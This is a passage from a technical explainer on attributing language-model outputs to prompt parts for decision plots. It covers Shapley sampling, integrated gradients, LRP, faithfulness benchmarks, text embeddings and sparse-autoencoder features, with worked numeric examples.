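A direct implementation of the Shapley formula calls the model on each coalition once for every part, so ten parts need 10,240 calls for only 1,024 coalitions. The repeated calls can also break additivity in a single run, because the model may score the same coalition differently each time. With two fields, the score for income alone is added to income's attribution and subtracted from debt's, at half weight each. If the model scores 0.6 the first time and 0.5 the second, the two terms don't cancel, and the sum of the attributions is off by 0.05. The error averages to zero over many runs, because both scores come from the same distribution,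 but a decision plot usually shows only one run.

Caching each coalition's score and reusing it cuts the calls to 1,024 and makes the attributions add up exactly. *llmSHAP* warns that caching can make the model look less random than it is in use. A cached plot explains one particular set of responses, and rerunning the analysis with an empty cache would give a different plot that also adds up. If the budget allows, it is better to average several responses for each coalition and cache the average. *llmSHAP* argues that repeated sampling reduces noise without restoring additivity, but that holds only if the software draws a new average each time the coalition comes up.

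Permutation sampling reuses scores without a separate cache. Within one order, the score after adding a part is also the starting score for the next part, so the changes sum to the full prompt's score minus the baseline score, even if the responses are random. All orders have the same total as long as they share those two scores.

According to the paper, the uncached method also satisfies the dummy condition, in the sense that a part gets zero if adding it never changes a measured score. But when responses are random, adding an irrelevant part will almost always change some measured score a little. Small steps in a decision plot may therefore come from the model's randomness rather than from the prompt.

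*llmSHAP* describes two ways to reduce the number of coalitions. Leave-one-out removes one part at a time from the full prompt. A sliding window takes a few neighbouring parts, computes Shapley values among them while keeping everything outside the window in the prompt, then moves along by one part and repeats. A part's attribution is its average Shapley value over the windows that contain it. With ten parts and windows of three, the sliding window needs 36 different prompts. Both methods lose additivity, as applicant A's prompt shows.

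| Method | Income | Debt | Purpose | End of the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 | +2.0 |
| Banzhaf values | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | +1.7 |
| Sliding window of two fields | 1.6 | 1.3 | 0.8 | +2.7 |
| Leave-one-out | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.4 | +4.8 |

Leave-one-out overshoots the most because it credits each field with the whole three-way interaction. The sliding window never scores a prompt with more than two fields missing, so it doesn't measure the baseline where the line starts.

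The first version of *llmSHAP* uses a game with four players, a to d, to prove that sliding-window values may not sum to the full score. The score is 1 for {a, b}, 1 for {b, c}, 2 for all four players and 0 for every other coalition. The proof gives the players 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 and 0, which sum to 1.25 instead of 2. But the paper's algorithm doesn't produce these values, because it keeps the players outside the window present and the proof leaves them out.

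In the window {a, b}, c and d are always present, and the score is 2 if both a and b are present and 0 otherwise, so a and b get 1 each instead of 1/2. The window {b, c} also gives 1 each to b and c. In the window {c, d}, the score starts at 1 because a and b are present, falls to 0 when only one of c and d is added, and rises to 2 when both are, so c and d get 0.5 each. Averaging over the windows gives 1, 1, 0.75 and 0.5 for a, b, c and d. These sum to 3.25 instead of the required 2, so the paper's conclusion holds, though the attributions are too large rather than too small. Symmetry also still fails, because a and c play identical roles but get 1 and 0.75.

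In the paper's experiment, GPT-4.1-mini diagnosed hypothetical patients from lists of symptoms, with each symptom as a feature. The score was the similarity between the text embeddings of the new and original responses. From four to ten symptoms, the running times of the cached and uncached Shapley methods grew exponentially, while those of leave-one-out and a sliding window of three grew roughly linearly. The timings came from only two runs for each number of symptoms. The cached method agreed most consistently with the uncached one, followed by the sliding window, and then leave-one-out, whose agreement fluctuated noticeably.

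Those comparisons used the uncached Shapley values as the standard, although those values contain random error. They also used cosine similarity, which compares the proportions of two sets of attributions and ignores their size. Applicant A's leave-one-out values have a cosine similarity of 0.99 to the exact Shapley values, but the line plotted from them ends at +4.8 instead of +2.0. A high cosine similarity is good evidence that a ranking is right, but a decision plot also needs the right step lengths.

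### Cheaper calls and predicted attributions

Most versions of a prompt share much of their text, and the model doesn't have to process the shared beginning each time. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026) puts the unchanged question first and the parts that vary after it. The software that runs the model can then store its intermediate results for the question and reuse them in every call, a technique called prefix caching. Combining several versions into one long call can require more computation, because the computation for attention grows with the square of the text's length.

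In the loan prompt, the fields come before the question, so prefix caching would save little computation. Moving the fields to the end would save more, but the plot would then explain the rearranged prompt, which the model may answer differently. The same paper also suggests using smaller models to reduce computation, but unless the smaller model is the one in use, the plot would explain the wrong model.

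TextGenSHAP estimates Shapley values for long inputs, using several speed-ups specific to language models. Its developers report that it cuts the time for token-level explanations from hours to minutes, and for document-level explanations to seconds. Plotting one row per document instead of one per token can therefore save much of the remaining time.

Another way to reduce the number of model calls is to explain a simpler model. *TokenShapley* (2025) uses a nearest-neighbour model, which compares a response token with similar stored examples, to find the part of a source text that supports the token. Shapley values for such a model can be calculated exactly and efficiently, so TokenShapley needs no random sampling. It improved the accuracy of token-level attribution by 11% to 23% on two benchmarks. This makes it useful for finding sources, but its values explain the nearest-neighbour model's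 score rather than the language model's probability, so a decision plot line built from them can't end at that probability.

*Amortized estimators* train a second model to predict attributions directly from a text, using careful Shapley estimates computed for many training texts. A new text then needs only one pass through the second model. In Yang's experiments, the predictor learned efficiently with only 10% of the training data, as measured by how well its rankings matched those from sampling 25 permutations. This measure again does not check the step lengths. The predictor's attributions were more faithful to the classifier than those from KernelSHAP with 200 samples, but less faithful than those from methods that used more computation.

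Predicted attributions need not add up to the actual change in score between the baseline and the full prompt. The usual correction is to score both, subtract the predicted total from the actual change, and divide the difference equally among the parts. If 20 attributions sum to 2.6 and the score actually rises by 3.0, each part gets an extra 0.02. The plotted line then ends at the model's output, but even an irrelevant word gets the extra 0.02. Amortization is worthwhile only with many similar prompts, such as thousands of loan applications from one template. If the template has only three fields, though, exact values take eight calls per application, so the predictor would save few calls.

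## Attributing an output to token embeddings with gradients

Sampling methods use only the model's scores, but a long prompt requires hundreds of them. Anyone who has the model's weights can compute gradients instead. One backward pass through the model gives the sensitivity of the output to every number in the input embeddings, and the compute it takes doesn't depend on how many rows the plot will have.

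A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when an input number changes slightly. A token's identity can't change slightly, because "debt" is one entry in the model's vocabulary and the next entry may be an unrelated word, with nothing in between. The token's embedding, however, is a list of real numbers (4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B). The first layer can still process the embedding if one of these numbers is raised by 0.001, so the output has a gradient with respect to each number.

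### Gradient times input

The simplest attribution multiplies each number in the embedding by its gradient and adds up the products. For token t, this gives

Rₜ = Σ xₜᵢ · ∂F/∂xₜᵢ,

where F is the output to explain, xₜᵢ is dimension i of the token's embedding, and the sum runs over the dimensions. If F were a linear function with no constant term, these scores would add up to the output exactly. A language model isn't linear, and the total can miss in either direction.

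The total of gradient times input can be larger than the output. For the product F = x₁x₂x₃ at (2, 3, 4), the output is 24. The gradient for x₁ is 3 × 4 = 12, so x₁ gets 2 × 12 = 24. The other two inputs also get 24 each, so the total is 72. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives an example where the total is too small. The function 1 − max(0, 1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit even though it raised the output from 0 to 1. A decision plot of gradient times input would therefore usually not end at the model's output.

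### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' remedy was *integrated gradients*, which averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline x′ to the actual input x:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

Here i runs over every dimension of every token's embedding, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the flat example with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half, so x gets 2 × 0.5 = 1. In the product example, each number gets 8, and the total is 24.

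The proof of completeness takes three steps:

1. Let g(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the output at a point on the path.
2. By the chain rule, g′(α) = Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂F/∂xᵢ, with the gradients taken at that point.
3. Integrate both sides from 0 to 1. The left side becomes g(1) − g(0) = F(x) − F(x′), and the right side becomes Σ φᵢ.

A decision-plot line that starts at F(x′) and adds these attributions therefore ends at the true output. By the same argument, other paths from x′ to x also give complete attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues chose the straight path because it is the only single path that always gives equal credit to two interchangeable features with equal values.

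Shapley values average over many paths, each of which switches on the features one at a time. The two methods give the same result for the product (8 each) but not in general. For the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), at (1, 3) with a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients give x₁ all the credit because x₁ is the smaller number all along the path. Shapley values give each number half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for one result over the other somewhat subjective. Either set of numbers can go in a decision plot, but a plot of integrated gradients should be labeled as such, since readers will otherwise assume it shows Shapley values.

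### One row per token

A single embedding dimension rarely means anything to a reader, so each token's row should show the sum of its dimensions' contributions. If a token had three dimensions with contributions −0.4, +0.9 and +0.1, its row would move the line by +0.6. Summing only regroups the terms of the total, so it preserves additivity.

Another way to get one number per token is the Euclidean norm, which here is √(0.16 + 0.81 + 0.01) = 0.99. A norm can't be negative, so it doesn't show whether a token raises or lowers the output, and the norms don't sum to the change in output. They can be used in a heatmap of importance but not in a decision plot.

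The attributions of a field's tokens can be summed in the same way. Merging income and debt into one player changed the Shapley value of the loan's purpose. With integrated gradients, merging fields can't change the attributions of other fields, because all parts of the prompt move along the path together, whether or not they share a row.

For longer responses, Captum has a gradient class that returns attributions for the log-probability of each response token and of the whole response. As with other teacher-forced attributions, the supplied response tokens can hide the prompt's influence. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* addresses this by passing attribution back to the prompt through the earlier response tokens. Using five base methods on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, this approach scored best in all 40 faithfulness tests on two datasets, by an average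 of 11%.

### Embedding baselines

For text, Sundararajan and colleagues set the baseline embeddings to zero. They concede that zeros are not a valid text input, but argue that training gives unimportant words small embeddings, so a zero embedding represents a word with no importance. Their text models were a question classifier and a recurrent translation system. The argument is doubtful for a current language model, which never learned to treat zeros as missing information and could give almost any score for "Yes" against "No" when given them. They also advise choosing a baseline whose score is near zero. This advice carries over more easily, because the difference between two answers' scores is zero when the model favors neither.

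Another option is the embedding of a padding token, which is at least a vector from the model's vocabulary. But many language models have no trained padding token, and software often substitutes the end-of-text token, which has its own meaning.

An "averaged baseline" can mean a single vector that is the average of many embeddings, in which case the line starts at the model's output for that vector. It can also mean a set of baselines whose attributions are averaged. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) shows that these averaged attributions sum to the output minus the mean output of the baselines, so the line has to start at that mean. If two baselines score −1.0 and +0.4, the line starts at −0.3, even if the average of their embeddings would score differently.

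The instructions should stay in place, as with a text baseline. In their translation example, Sundararajan and colleagues zeroed the embeddings of every token except the start and end markers. If we zero only the three fields of the loan prompt, the instruction tokens get an attribution of exactly zero, because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for them. Another applicant's values can also serve as the baseline, but both versions need the same number of token positions, so "a wedding" would need padding to match "a car for work".

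### Errors along the path

Halfway along the path, each embedding is the midpoint between the baseline vector and a word's vector, and it usually matches no word. Sundararajan and colleagues raise a similar objection to Shapley values, whose coalitions mix the input with the baseline and may be unlike anything the model was trained on. Both objections are fair, but people can read a coalition and judge whether it makes sense, which they can't do with a midpoint between the vector for "debt" and a zero vector.

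Software approximates the integral by adding up gradients at m points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the true change, although their translation system needed 100 to 1,000. Their formula uses the gradient at the far end of each interval. For the product example, this gives a total of 26.3 instead of 24 with 16 points. Using the midpoint of each interval gives 23.98 with the same number of points.

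Normalization can make the error worse. Llama models rescale each vector to a standard size before the first attention layer, so half of an embedding gives that layer much the same input as the whole one. When the path starts from zero, much of the change can therefore happen early, where evenly spaced points may be too far apart to capture it. If the total is off, the way to fix it is to add points rather than adjust every row by the same amount.

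### Position and access

GPT-2 and BERT add a position vector to each token's embedding. If the software zeroes the sum of the two, a token's row combines the effect of the word with the effect of its place in the text. If it zeroes only the word's embedding, the baseline keeps the positions. Llama models apply position inside the attention layers, so zeroing the embeddings leaves the prompt's length and every token's position in the baseline. The effect of position is then part of the base value and gets no row. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) calls positional attribution "the missing ingredient" in explaining transformers in its subtitle.

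None of these methods works through an API that returns only text or log-probabilities. Some providers sell text embeddings, but each one represents a whole passage and comes from a separate model, so no gradient connects it to the chat model's answer. In practice, gradient attribution requires a model with open weights.

### GradientSHAP and DeepSHAP

GradientSHAP estimates integrated gradients by random sampling. For each sample, the software picks a baseline from a set and a random point on the path from that baseline to the input. It multiplies the gradient at that point by the difference between the input and the baseline, then averages the results over all samples.

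*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes GradientSHAP as approximating Shapley-style credit, but with more samples its values approach averaged integrated gradients, so it would still give x₁ all the credit for min(x₁, x₂). These averages equal Shapley values if the model is a sum of products in which no feature appears twice in the same product. A transformer's softmax and normalization steps don't have this form.

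A GradientSHAP line starts at the mean output of the baselines, but it ends at the true output only on average. With 50 random points, the total for the product example has a standard error of about 3, or 13% of the output. Evenly spaced points are much more accurate when there is only one baseline.

DeepSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee proposed together with SHAP, builds on the earlier method DeepLIFT. DeepLIFT replaces the gradient of each component in the network with a ratio, the change in the component's output from the baseline divided by the change in its input. In the flat example this ratio is (1 − 0)/(2 − 0) = 0.5, and multiplying it by the change in x, which is 2, gives x its full credit of 1. DeepSHAP passes such ratios back through the layers and averages the results over several baselines. Because it combines Shapley values for small components of the model, the result generally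 only approximates the Shapley values of the whole model.

A DeepSHAP line ends at the true output if the rule for every component accounts for the full change in that component's output. This is harder to guarantee in a transformer than in a simpler network, because attention multiplies quantities that both depend on the prompt. If the software has no rule for such a step and uses an ordinary gradient there, the attributions can add up to the wrong total, so their sum needs checking for each prompt.

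### Layer-wise relevance propagation

*Layer-wise relevance propagation*, or LRP, starts with the output and distributes it backwards, one layer at a time, until all of it reaches the input tokens. In a linear layer, each input gets a share in proportion to its contribution:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [ zᵢwᵢⱼ / (Σₖ zₖwₖⱼ + bⱼ) ] × Rⱼ,

where zᵢ is the value of input i, wᵢⱼ is its weight for output j, bⱼ is a constant called the bias, and Rⱼ is the relevance that output j received from the layer above. Implementations add a small number to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. If two inputs contribute +3 and −1 to an output of 2, and that output has a relevance of 2, they get +3 and −1.

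Attention needs a further rule because its output is a product of attention weights and value vectors, which hold the information that each position passes on. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares two such rules. CP-LRP treats the attention weights as constants and sends all the relevance to the values, so a word in the question gets no credit for making the model attend to the debt figure. The other rule, from *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024), gives half of the relevance to the values and half to the attention weights, and passes the second half further back through the softmax.

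Equal splitting makes the result depend on the order in which the network multiplies. For 2 × 3 × 4, computing (2 × 3) × 4 assigns contributions of 6, 6 and 12 to 2, 3 and 4, while computing 2 × (3 × 4) assigns 12, 6 and 6. Integrated gradients assign 8 to each number either way, because they depend only on the function, not on how the network computes it. You et al. also found that CP-LRP agreed better than AttnLRP with leave-one-out scores for BERT on two sentiment datasets. This is weak support for using CP-LRP in a decision plot, because leave-one-out credits each part with the full effect of any interaction it is involved in.

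An LRP line starts at a base value of zero, which is a convention rather than a measured score, and should end at the output. Biases can keep it from getting there. If a bias of 2 were added to the example's output of 2, the output and its relevance would be 4, but the inputs would still get +3 and −1, and the bias would get the other 2. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that this technically violates the rule that each layer passes on all the relevance it receives. As Arras, Puri and colleagues note in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), the token scores add up to the output only if all biases are zero. Llama's linear layers have no biases, so CP-LRP should come close, but AttnLRP's softmax rule loses some relevance even without biases.

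A separate row for the unattributed remainder would let the line end at the true output without changing the tokens' scores. Special tokens, such as the beginning-of-text token, also need a row if they have any relevance.

An attribution method can rank inputs well even when its relevance scores don't add up to the model's output. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) extended AttnLRP to image transformers with layers for which AttnLRP had no rules. In five models, the total relevance fell to zero or grew to several times the output, but the relevance maps still located objects well.

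### Comparisons on language models

Arras and colleagues tested the methods on subject-verb agreement, using the difference between the logits of the singular and plural verb forms as the output. The scores below are the share of sentences in which the verb's subject, the correct answer, was among the two highest-ranked tokens. ALTI-Logit is another decomposition method, which attributes part of the output to the model's feed-forward blocks instead of to the tokens.

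| Method | GPT-2 XL | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.779 | 0.885 |
| LRP with constant attention weights | 0.823 | 0.747 |
| ALTI-Logit | 0.885 | 0.614 |
| Gradient times input | 0.321 | 0.377 |
| Random scores | 0.277 | 0.241 |

Gradient times input was only somewhat better than random scores on either model. The best method differed between the two models, and Arras and colleagues could not explain why. They left out integrated gradients because there is usually no way to choose the baseline and the number of steps without known right answers. *ICE* (2026) compared gradients with attention weights and also found that the better method depended on the setting. In French, gradients scored 73.4% and attention 59.6% for LFM2, while in German attention scored slightly higher than gradients for Qwen.

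Huang and Chan (2026) compared more methods on larger models in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*. They first pointed out a flaw in two existing measures that randomly zero token embeddings, using the attribution scores as probabilities. A method with higher average scores keeps more of the text and can look more faithful for that reason alone. On movie reviews, random scores kept an expected 80 words and integrated gradients only 18, and random scores did better on the measure that keeps high-scoring tokens, 0.132 to 0.089.

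The correction raises every score to a power, chosen so that each method keeps the same expected share of the text, and repeats the test for shares from 5% to 95%. One corrected measure is how close the model's output probabilities stay to the original ones when only the high-scoring tokens are kept. The other is how far the probabilities move when those tokens are removed. Higher values are better on both measures.

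Huang and Chan also propose a method of their own, Grad-ELLM, which gives token i the score

Hᵢ = max(0, Σ w_c λᵢ v_ic),

where v_ic is channel c of the token's value vector in an attention layer, λᵢ is a softened attention weight, and w_c is the gradient of the next token's logit with respect to that channel of the layer's output. The method then combines several layers and normalizes the result.

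The tests used three classification datasets and two generation datasets. The table gives the average results for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, along with the time to explain one movie review with the 8B version. Saliency uses the gradient alone, and Value Zeroing zeroes one token's representation at a time.

| Method | Seconds per review (8B) | Keeping tokens (70B) | Removing tokens (70B) |
|---|---|---|---|
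| Attention weights | 0.31 | 0.619 | 0.416 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.32 | 0.593 | 0.420 |
| Gradient times input | 0.63 | 0.595 | 0.372 |
| Saliency | 0.63 | 0.603 | 0.385 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.95 | 0.590 | 0.370 |
| Integrated gradients | 6.45 | 0.601 | 0.366 |
| Value Zeroing | 45.20 | 0.593 | 0.378 |
| Random scores | – | 0.510 | 0.377 |

Grad-ELLM had the best average score for removing tokens, but only because of BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages. On the other four datasets, attention weights did better, averaging 0.402 to Grad-ELLM's 0.392. Huang and Chan also tuned the number of layers in Grad-ELLM for each dataset and model, but ran most of the other methods with default settings.

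Integrated gradients did slightly worse than random scores when tokens were removed, which is more troubling for decision plots. This may be partly because Huang and Chan used only 16 steps to save memory, while Sundararajan and colleagues recommend 20 to 300. With the 8B model, integrated gradients did beat random scores on average when Huang and Chan inserted or deleted tokens in order of rank, so the ranking contained some information, but it may be incomplete. *DMDIntel* (2026) found that on a hate-speech dataset, integrated gradients picked out explicit slurs and other target terms but missed words that mattered through context.

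Grad-ELLM's scores can't form a decision-plot line, because the method discards negative contributions and normalizes the rest. Scores from integrated gradients can, if the method uses enough steps. But both corrected measures require scores between 0 and 1, so they can't show whether an attribution has the right sign or whether the total matches the output.

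## Using text embeddings and hidden states as features

The methods so far attribute an output to parts of the prompt. Another approach, closer to how decision plots are used on tabular data, turns each text into a table row. An embedding model converts any passage into a fixed-length vector, called a text embedding, so a thousand loan applications become a table with a thousand rows and several hundred columns. An analyst can train a classifier on that table and explain it with SHAP, just as if the columns were age and income.

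A decision plot for a classifier that takes text embeddings or hidden states as features is usually unreadable, because nobody knows what the individual columns stand for. The setup still meets every technical requirement of the plot. The classifier returns one number, other texts supply replacement values, each column holds the same dimension for every text, and the attributions add up from the average prediction to the prediction for the text being explained.

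### Each dimension as a column

Take a linear classifier that computes log-odds from an embedding h:

f(h) = b + Σ wⱼhⱼ,

where wⱼ is the weight of dimension j and b is a constant. If an absent dimension takes its average value h̄ⱼ from the training data, adding dimension j changes the output by the same amount whichever other dimensions are present. Its Shapley value is therefore that amount,

φⱼ = wⱼ(hⱼ − h̄ⱼ),

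and the line starts at b + Σ wⱼh̄ⱼ, the average log-odds over the training data. The formula ignores correlations between dimensions. A value function that fills in missing dimensions according to the ones present can give different results, and *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) compares the two approaches on a pair of highly correlated features.

The choice of baseline can reverse the direction of a step. A dimension with a weight of 0.5, a value of 2 and an average of 3 contributes −0.5 against the average but +1.0 against zero. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison for integrated gradients in which these two baselines could give most features opposite signs.

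These attributions explain the classifier, not the language model that made the embedding. The embedding model converts "$60,000" and the text around it into numbers before the plot's line starts, and the plot doesn't show how. The same limit applies to a classifier trained on a chat model's hidden states. The classifier may rely on information about debt in those states that the chat model never uses in its own answer.

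*The power of context* (2026) uses embedding dimensions directly as features in a random forest that classifies near synonyms in Modern Hindi by the origin of the word. No dimension stood out, and even the most important one had SHAP values only between −0.10 and +0.06. This suggests that many dimensions each hold a little of the information. A decision plot of these values would be poor because, with hundreds of small steps and 20 visible rows, much of each line's movement would happen below the lowest row shown.

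### Rotating the columns

The dimensions themselves can be arbitrary, which is a bigger problem than the number of rows. Suppose the classifier's weights are (1, 0), the text's embedding is (2, 1), and the baseline is zero, and we then rotate the weights and the embedding by 45 degrees.

| | First dimension | Second dimension | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1 | 0 | |
| Embedding | 2 | 1 | |
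| Contributions | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Weights after rotation | 0.71 | 0.71 | |
| Embedding after rotation | 0.71 | 2.12 | |
| Contributions after rotation | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |

The rotation doesn't change the classifier's output for this text or any other. Both sets of contributions are exact Shapley values and pass the additivity check, but the second dimension contributes nothing in the first plot and three quarters of the prediction in the second.

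Rotation also leaves all distances and cosine similarities between embeddings unchanged, so training an embedding model only to place similar texts close together doesn't favor any particular set of axes. A logistic regression with the usual squared penalty on its weights would learn rotated weights from the rotated data and make the same predictions. A random forest splits on one column at a time, so rotation would generally change its predictions. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out that hidden states can also be rotated, along with all the matrices that read from and write to them, without changing what the model does. This argument sets aside normalization, which complicates it a little.

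Ordinary tables seem to avoid this problem because the usual changes affect one column at a time. Temperature, for example, gets the same attribution in Celsius as in Fahrenheit under a condition that *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) calls affine scale invariance. Rotating an embedding mixes its columns. One could also mix the columns of a census table by replacing age and working hours with their sum and difference, but there is little reason to, because the original columns are meaningful.

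One solution is to give the whole embedding a single row in the plot. If all its dimensions are included or excluded together, rotation can't affect the attribution, provided the baseline rotates with them. For a model that combines a text with ordinary columns, the plot might have rows for income, debt and "application letter". This is crude, but it works as long as the reader doesn't need to know which parts of the letter mattered.

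### From the embedding back to the words

A decision plot of embedding dimensions doesn't show how the text affects the embedding. To include that step, the analyst can treat the embedding model and the classifier as one model. Masking part of the text, computing a new embedding and classifying it gives a score for each coalition, so the plot's rows can be words or template fields. An analyst with access to both models' weights can also use integrated gradients to attribute the classifier's output to the token embeddings.

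When the text embedding is the average of the final hidden states of n tokens, a linear classifier's score splits exactly into one term per position, (w · hₜ)/n, plus the constant. The hidden state at "debt" also contains information from other words, so its row shows the contribution of the hidden state at that position, not necessarily that of the word itself.

Some methods track these mixtures through the network. *DePass* (2025) splits each hidden state into one component per input token, starting at the embeddings, and updates the components layer by layer. It then multiplies each final component by the output weights for a chosen token, and the results sum to that token's logit. *DecompX* (2023) also decomposes hidden states by token through the layers, and includes the bias terms in the normalization steps, which earlier work left out. A decision plot can show these token contributions,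 but they aren't Shapley values because neither method measures the output with a token absent.

### Sparse features

Another way to get readable rows is to replace the dimensions with features that correspond to recognizable concepts. A *sparse autoencoder* learns such features from a model's hidden states. It computes a long list of feature values z from a hidden state h, then tries to rebuild h from them:

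z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc), ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

The function σ often sets negative values to zero. Training minimizes the squared difference between h and ĥ plus a penalty on the size of z, so only a few features are active for any one token. The penalty also gives the features preferred axes, because rotating z would usually produce many small nonzero values and a higher penalty.

Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, used sparse features to detect AI-written text. They took features from four layers of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, and kept each feature's highest value in each document. A second language model briefly described each feature from example texts. To test each description, the same model used it to predict how strongly the feature would respond to 50 documents. The researchers kept only features whose predicted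 and actual rankings had a correlation of about 0.7 or more, then trained a logistic regression on them.

The table gives the AUC of the resulting classifiers in percent. AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random AI text above a random human one, so guessing scores 50. The first column of results is for texts like those in training, and the other two are for texts from elsewhere.

| Classifier | COLING, similar texts | COLING test | RAID |
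|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma fine-tuned as a detector | 99.8 | 85.6 | 93.6 |
| Features of the fine-tuned detector | 99.2 | 82.4 | 92.0 |
| Features of the original Gemma | 95.2 | 88.2 | 93.0 |
| The same, with the autoencoder adapted to the task | 96.9 | 95.3 | 94.5 |
| Counts of punctuation, function words and so on | 81.9 | 77.7 | 77.5 |

Using readable features did not reduce accuracy much on familiar texts, and the adapted version scored well above the neural detector on the COLING test. However, filtering by description lowered the AUC of one classifier, which used the original Gemma's unadapted features, from 94.2 to 88.2 on that test.

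Dugan and colleagues explain a prediction by listing the features with the largest net contributions, which provides most of what a decision plot needs. Zero is a natural baseline for each feature because it means the feature isn't active in the text, so the line can start at the regression's constant and move by βₖzₖ for each feature k, where βₖ is the feature's weight and zₖ is its value. The same features also recur as rows from one document to the next. However, the plot explains the new logistic regression. The version that is most accurate on unfamiliar text uses the original Gemma's features and doesn't involve the fine-tuned detector. The version built from the detector has similar accuracy, but that doesn't prove that it makes the same decisions as the detector for the same reasons.

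An analyst who wants to explain an existing linear classifier can keep its weights w and split its score instead:

w · h = w · b_dec + Σ zₖ(w · dₖ) + w · (h − ĥ),

where dₖ is the vector that feature k adds to the reconstruction. The last term is the part of the hidden state that the autoencoder failed to rebuild, and it needs its own row. If the constant terms come to 0.2, two active features contribute +1.5 and −0.4, and the true score is 2.0, the error row has to contribute +0.7. Leaving it out would end the line at 1.3. A large error row is a useful warning that the named features don't account for the prediction.

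The label on a row is also only a summary of when the feature is active. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents SAEfarer, a tool that helps users check what a feature means. For a feature that responds to sports statistics in news articles, it displays example passages, the classifier's errors on articles that activate the feature, and the relation between the feature's strength and the predicted probabilities. That relation is a correlation and can't replace the attribution in the plot. Users who doubt a row's label can also type in a new sentence and see whether the feature responds.

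### Rows that start with a name

The rows of a decision plot are easier to label when each embedding dimension has a meaning assigned in advance. *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions* (2026) reviews embeddings of this kind. In one design, a dimension is the text's similarity to a fixed *anchor text*. In another, it is the answer to a question, such as "Does the applicant mention a debt?", and the plot can use the question as the row label. According to the paper, the second design is less prone to ambiguity because its embeddings are sparse. However, an influence that no question covers will either be missing from the plot or end up in the rows of related questions.

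A language model can also write the features. In *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models* (2025), the features are short documented programs that compute numbers from a text. For a detector of AI text, two of the top three features by SHAP value, computed on 150 training examples, are easy to understand: the share of quotation marks that are curly rather than straight, and the share of characters inside parentheses. Curly quotes may reflect how someone formatted the dataset more than who wrote the text. A reader can suspect this because the row has a descriptive name instead of a label like "dimension 14".

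Barlier and Skrlj (2026), in *LLMs as Feature Engineers for Text-and-Tabular Prediction*, compared such features with text embeddings. Their method repeats three steps:

1. GPT-5.4 receives pairs of examples that the current model ranks in the wrong order and proposes about 90 features that might separate them. Each has a name, a description and a short list of allowed values.
2. GPT-4.1-nano, a cheaper model, picks a value of each feature for every text.
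3. A search adds features to the table's ordinary columns one at a time, keeping the one that most improves a model made of decision trees, up to a limit of ten.

The tasks were to predict whether Kickstarter projects would succeed, whether Amazon customers would find a book review helpful, and whether a Stack Overflow question was high quality. The table gives the AUC on a scale from 0 to 1. TF-IDF measures word frequency and gives more weight to rare words.

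| Columns | Kickstarter | Amazon Books | Stack Overflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary columns only | 0.744 | 0.761 | 0.854 |
| With TF-IDF | 0.753 | 0.825 | 0.947 |
| With text embeddings | 0.757 | 0.820 | 0.951 |
| With ten written features | 0.764 | 0.837 | 0.932 |
| With written features and embeddings | 0.768 | 0.848 | 0.961 |
| With all three | 0.769 | 0.851 | 0.970 |

Ten readable features beat the embeddings on two of the three datasets. The embeddings came from MiniLM, a small model, and were reduced to 50 dimensions, so a stronger embedding might have done better. The most accurate model on every dataset includes 100 unnamed columns, 50 from the embeddings and 50 from TF-IDF. On Stack Overflow, removing these columns lowers the AUC from 0.970 to 0.932. The model could instead keep them, and the decision plot could group them into one row showing the rest of the text's influence.

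A written feature had the highest average absolute SHAP value on each dataset. For Stack Overflow, it was the spelling and capitalization of the title, at 1.10, ahead of the question's main tag at 0.67. For Amazon, it was the kind of material the reviewer discusses, at 0.59, while the highest-ranked ordinary column, the date of the review, had 0.35. Barlier and Skrlj conclude that their features dominate the rankings, but the model they explained used only ordinary columns and written features, without embeddings. The rankings therefore can't show that written features matter more than embeddings when a model has both.

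The Kickstarter figure is odd. The top feature, how specific the title's main noun is, has an average absolute SHAP value of 2.25, while the next feature has 0.24. SHAP values on a probability scale can't exceed 1, so these are presumably in log-odds. If the top feature raised half the projects by 2.25 and lowered the other half by the same amount, starting from the base rate of about 40%, their predicted chances of success would be 86% and 7%. A well-calibrated model with that spread would have an AUC of about 0.90, but this one has 0.764. Perhaps the feature's values are very unevenly distributed, or the SHAP calculation used an unrepresentative baseline.

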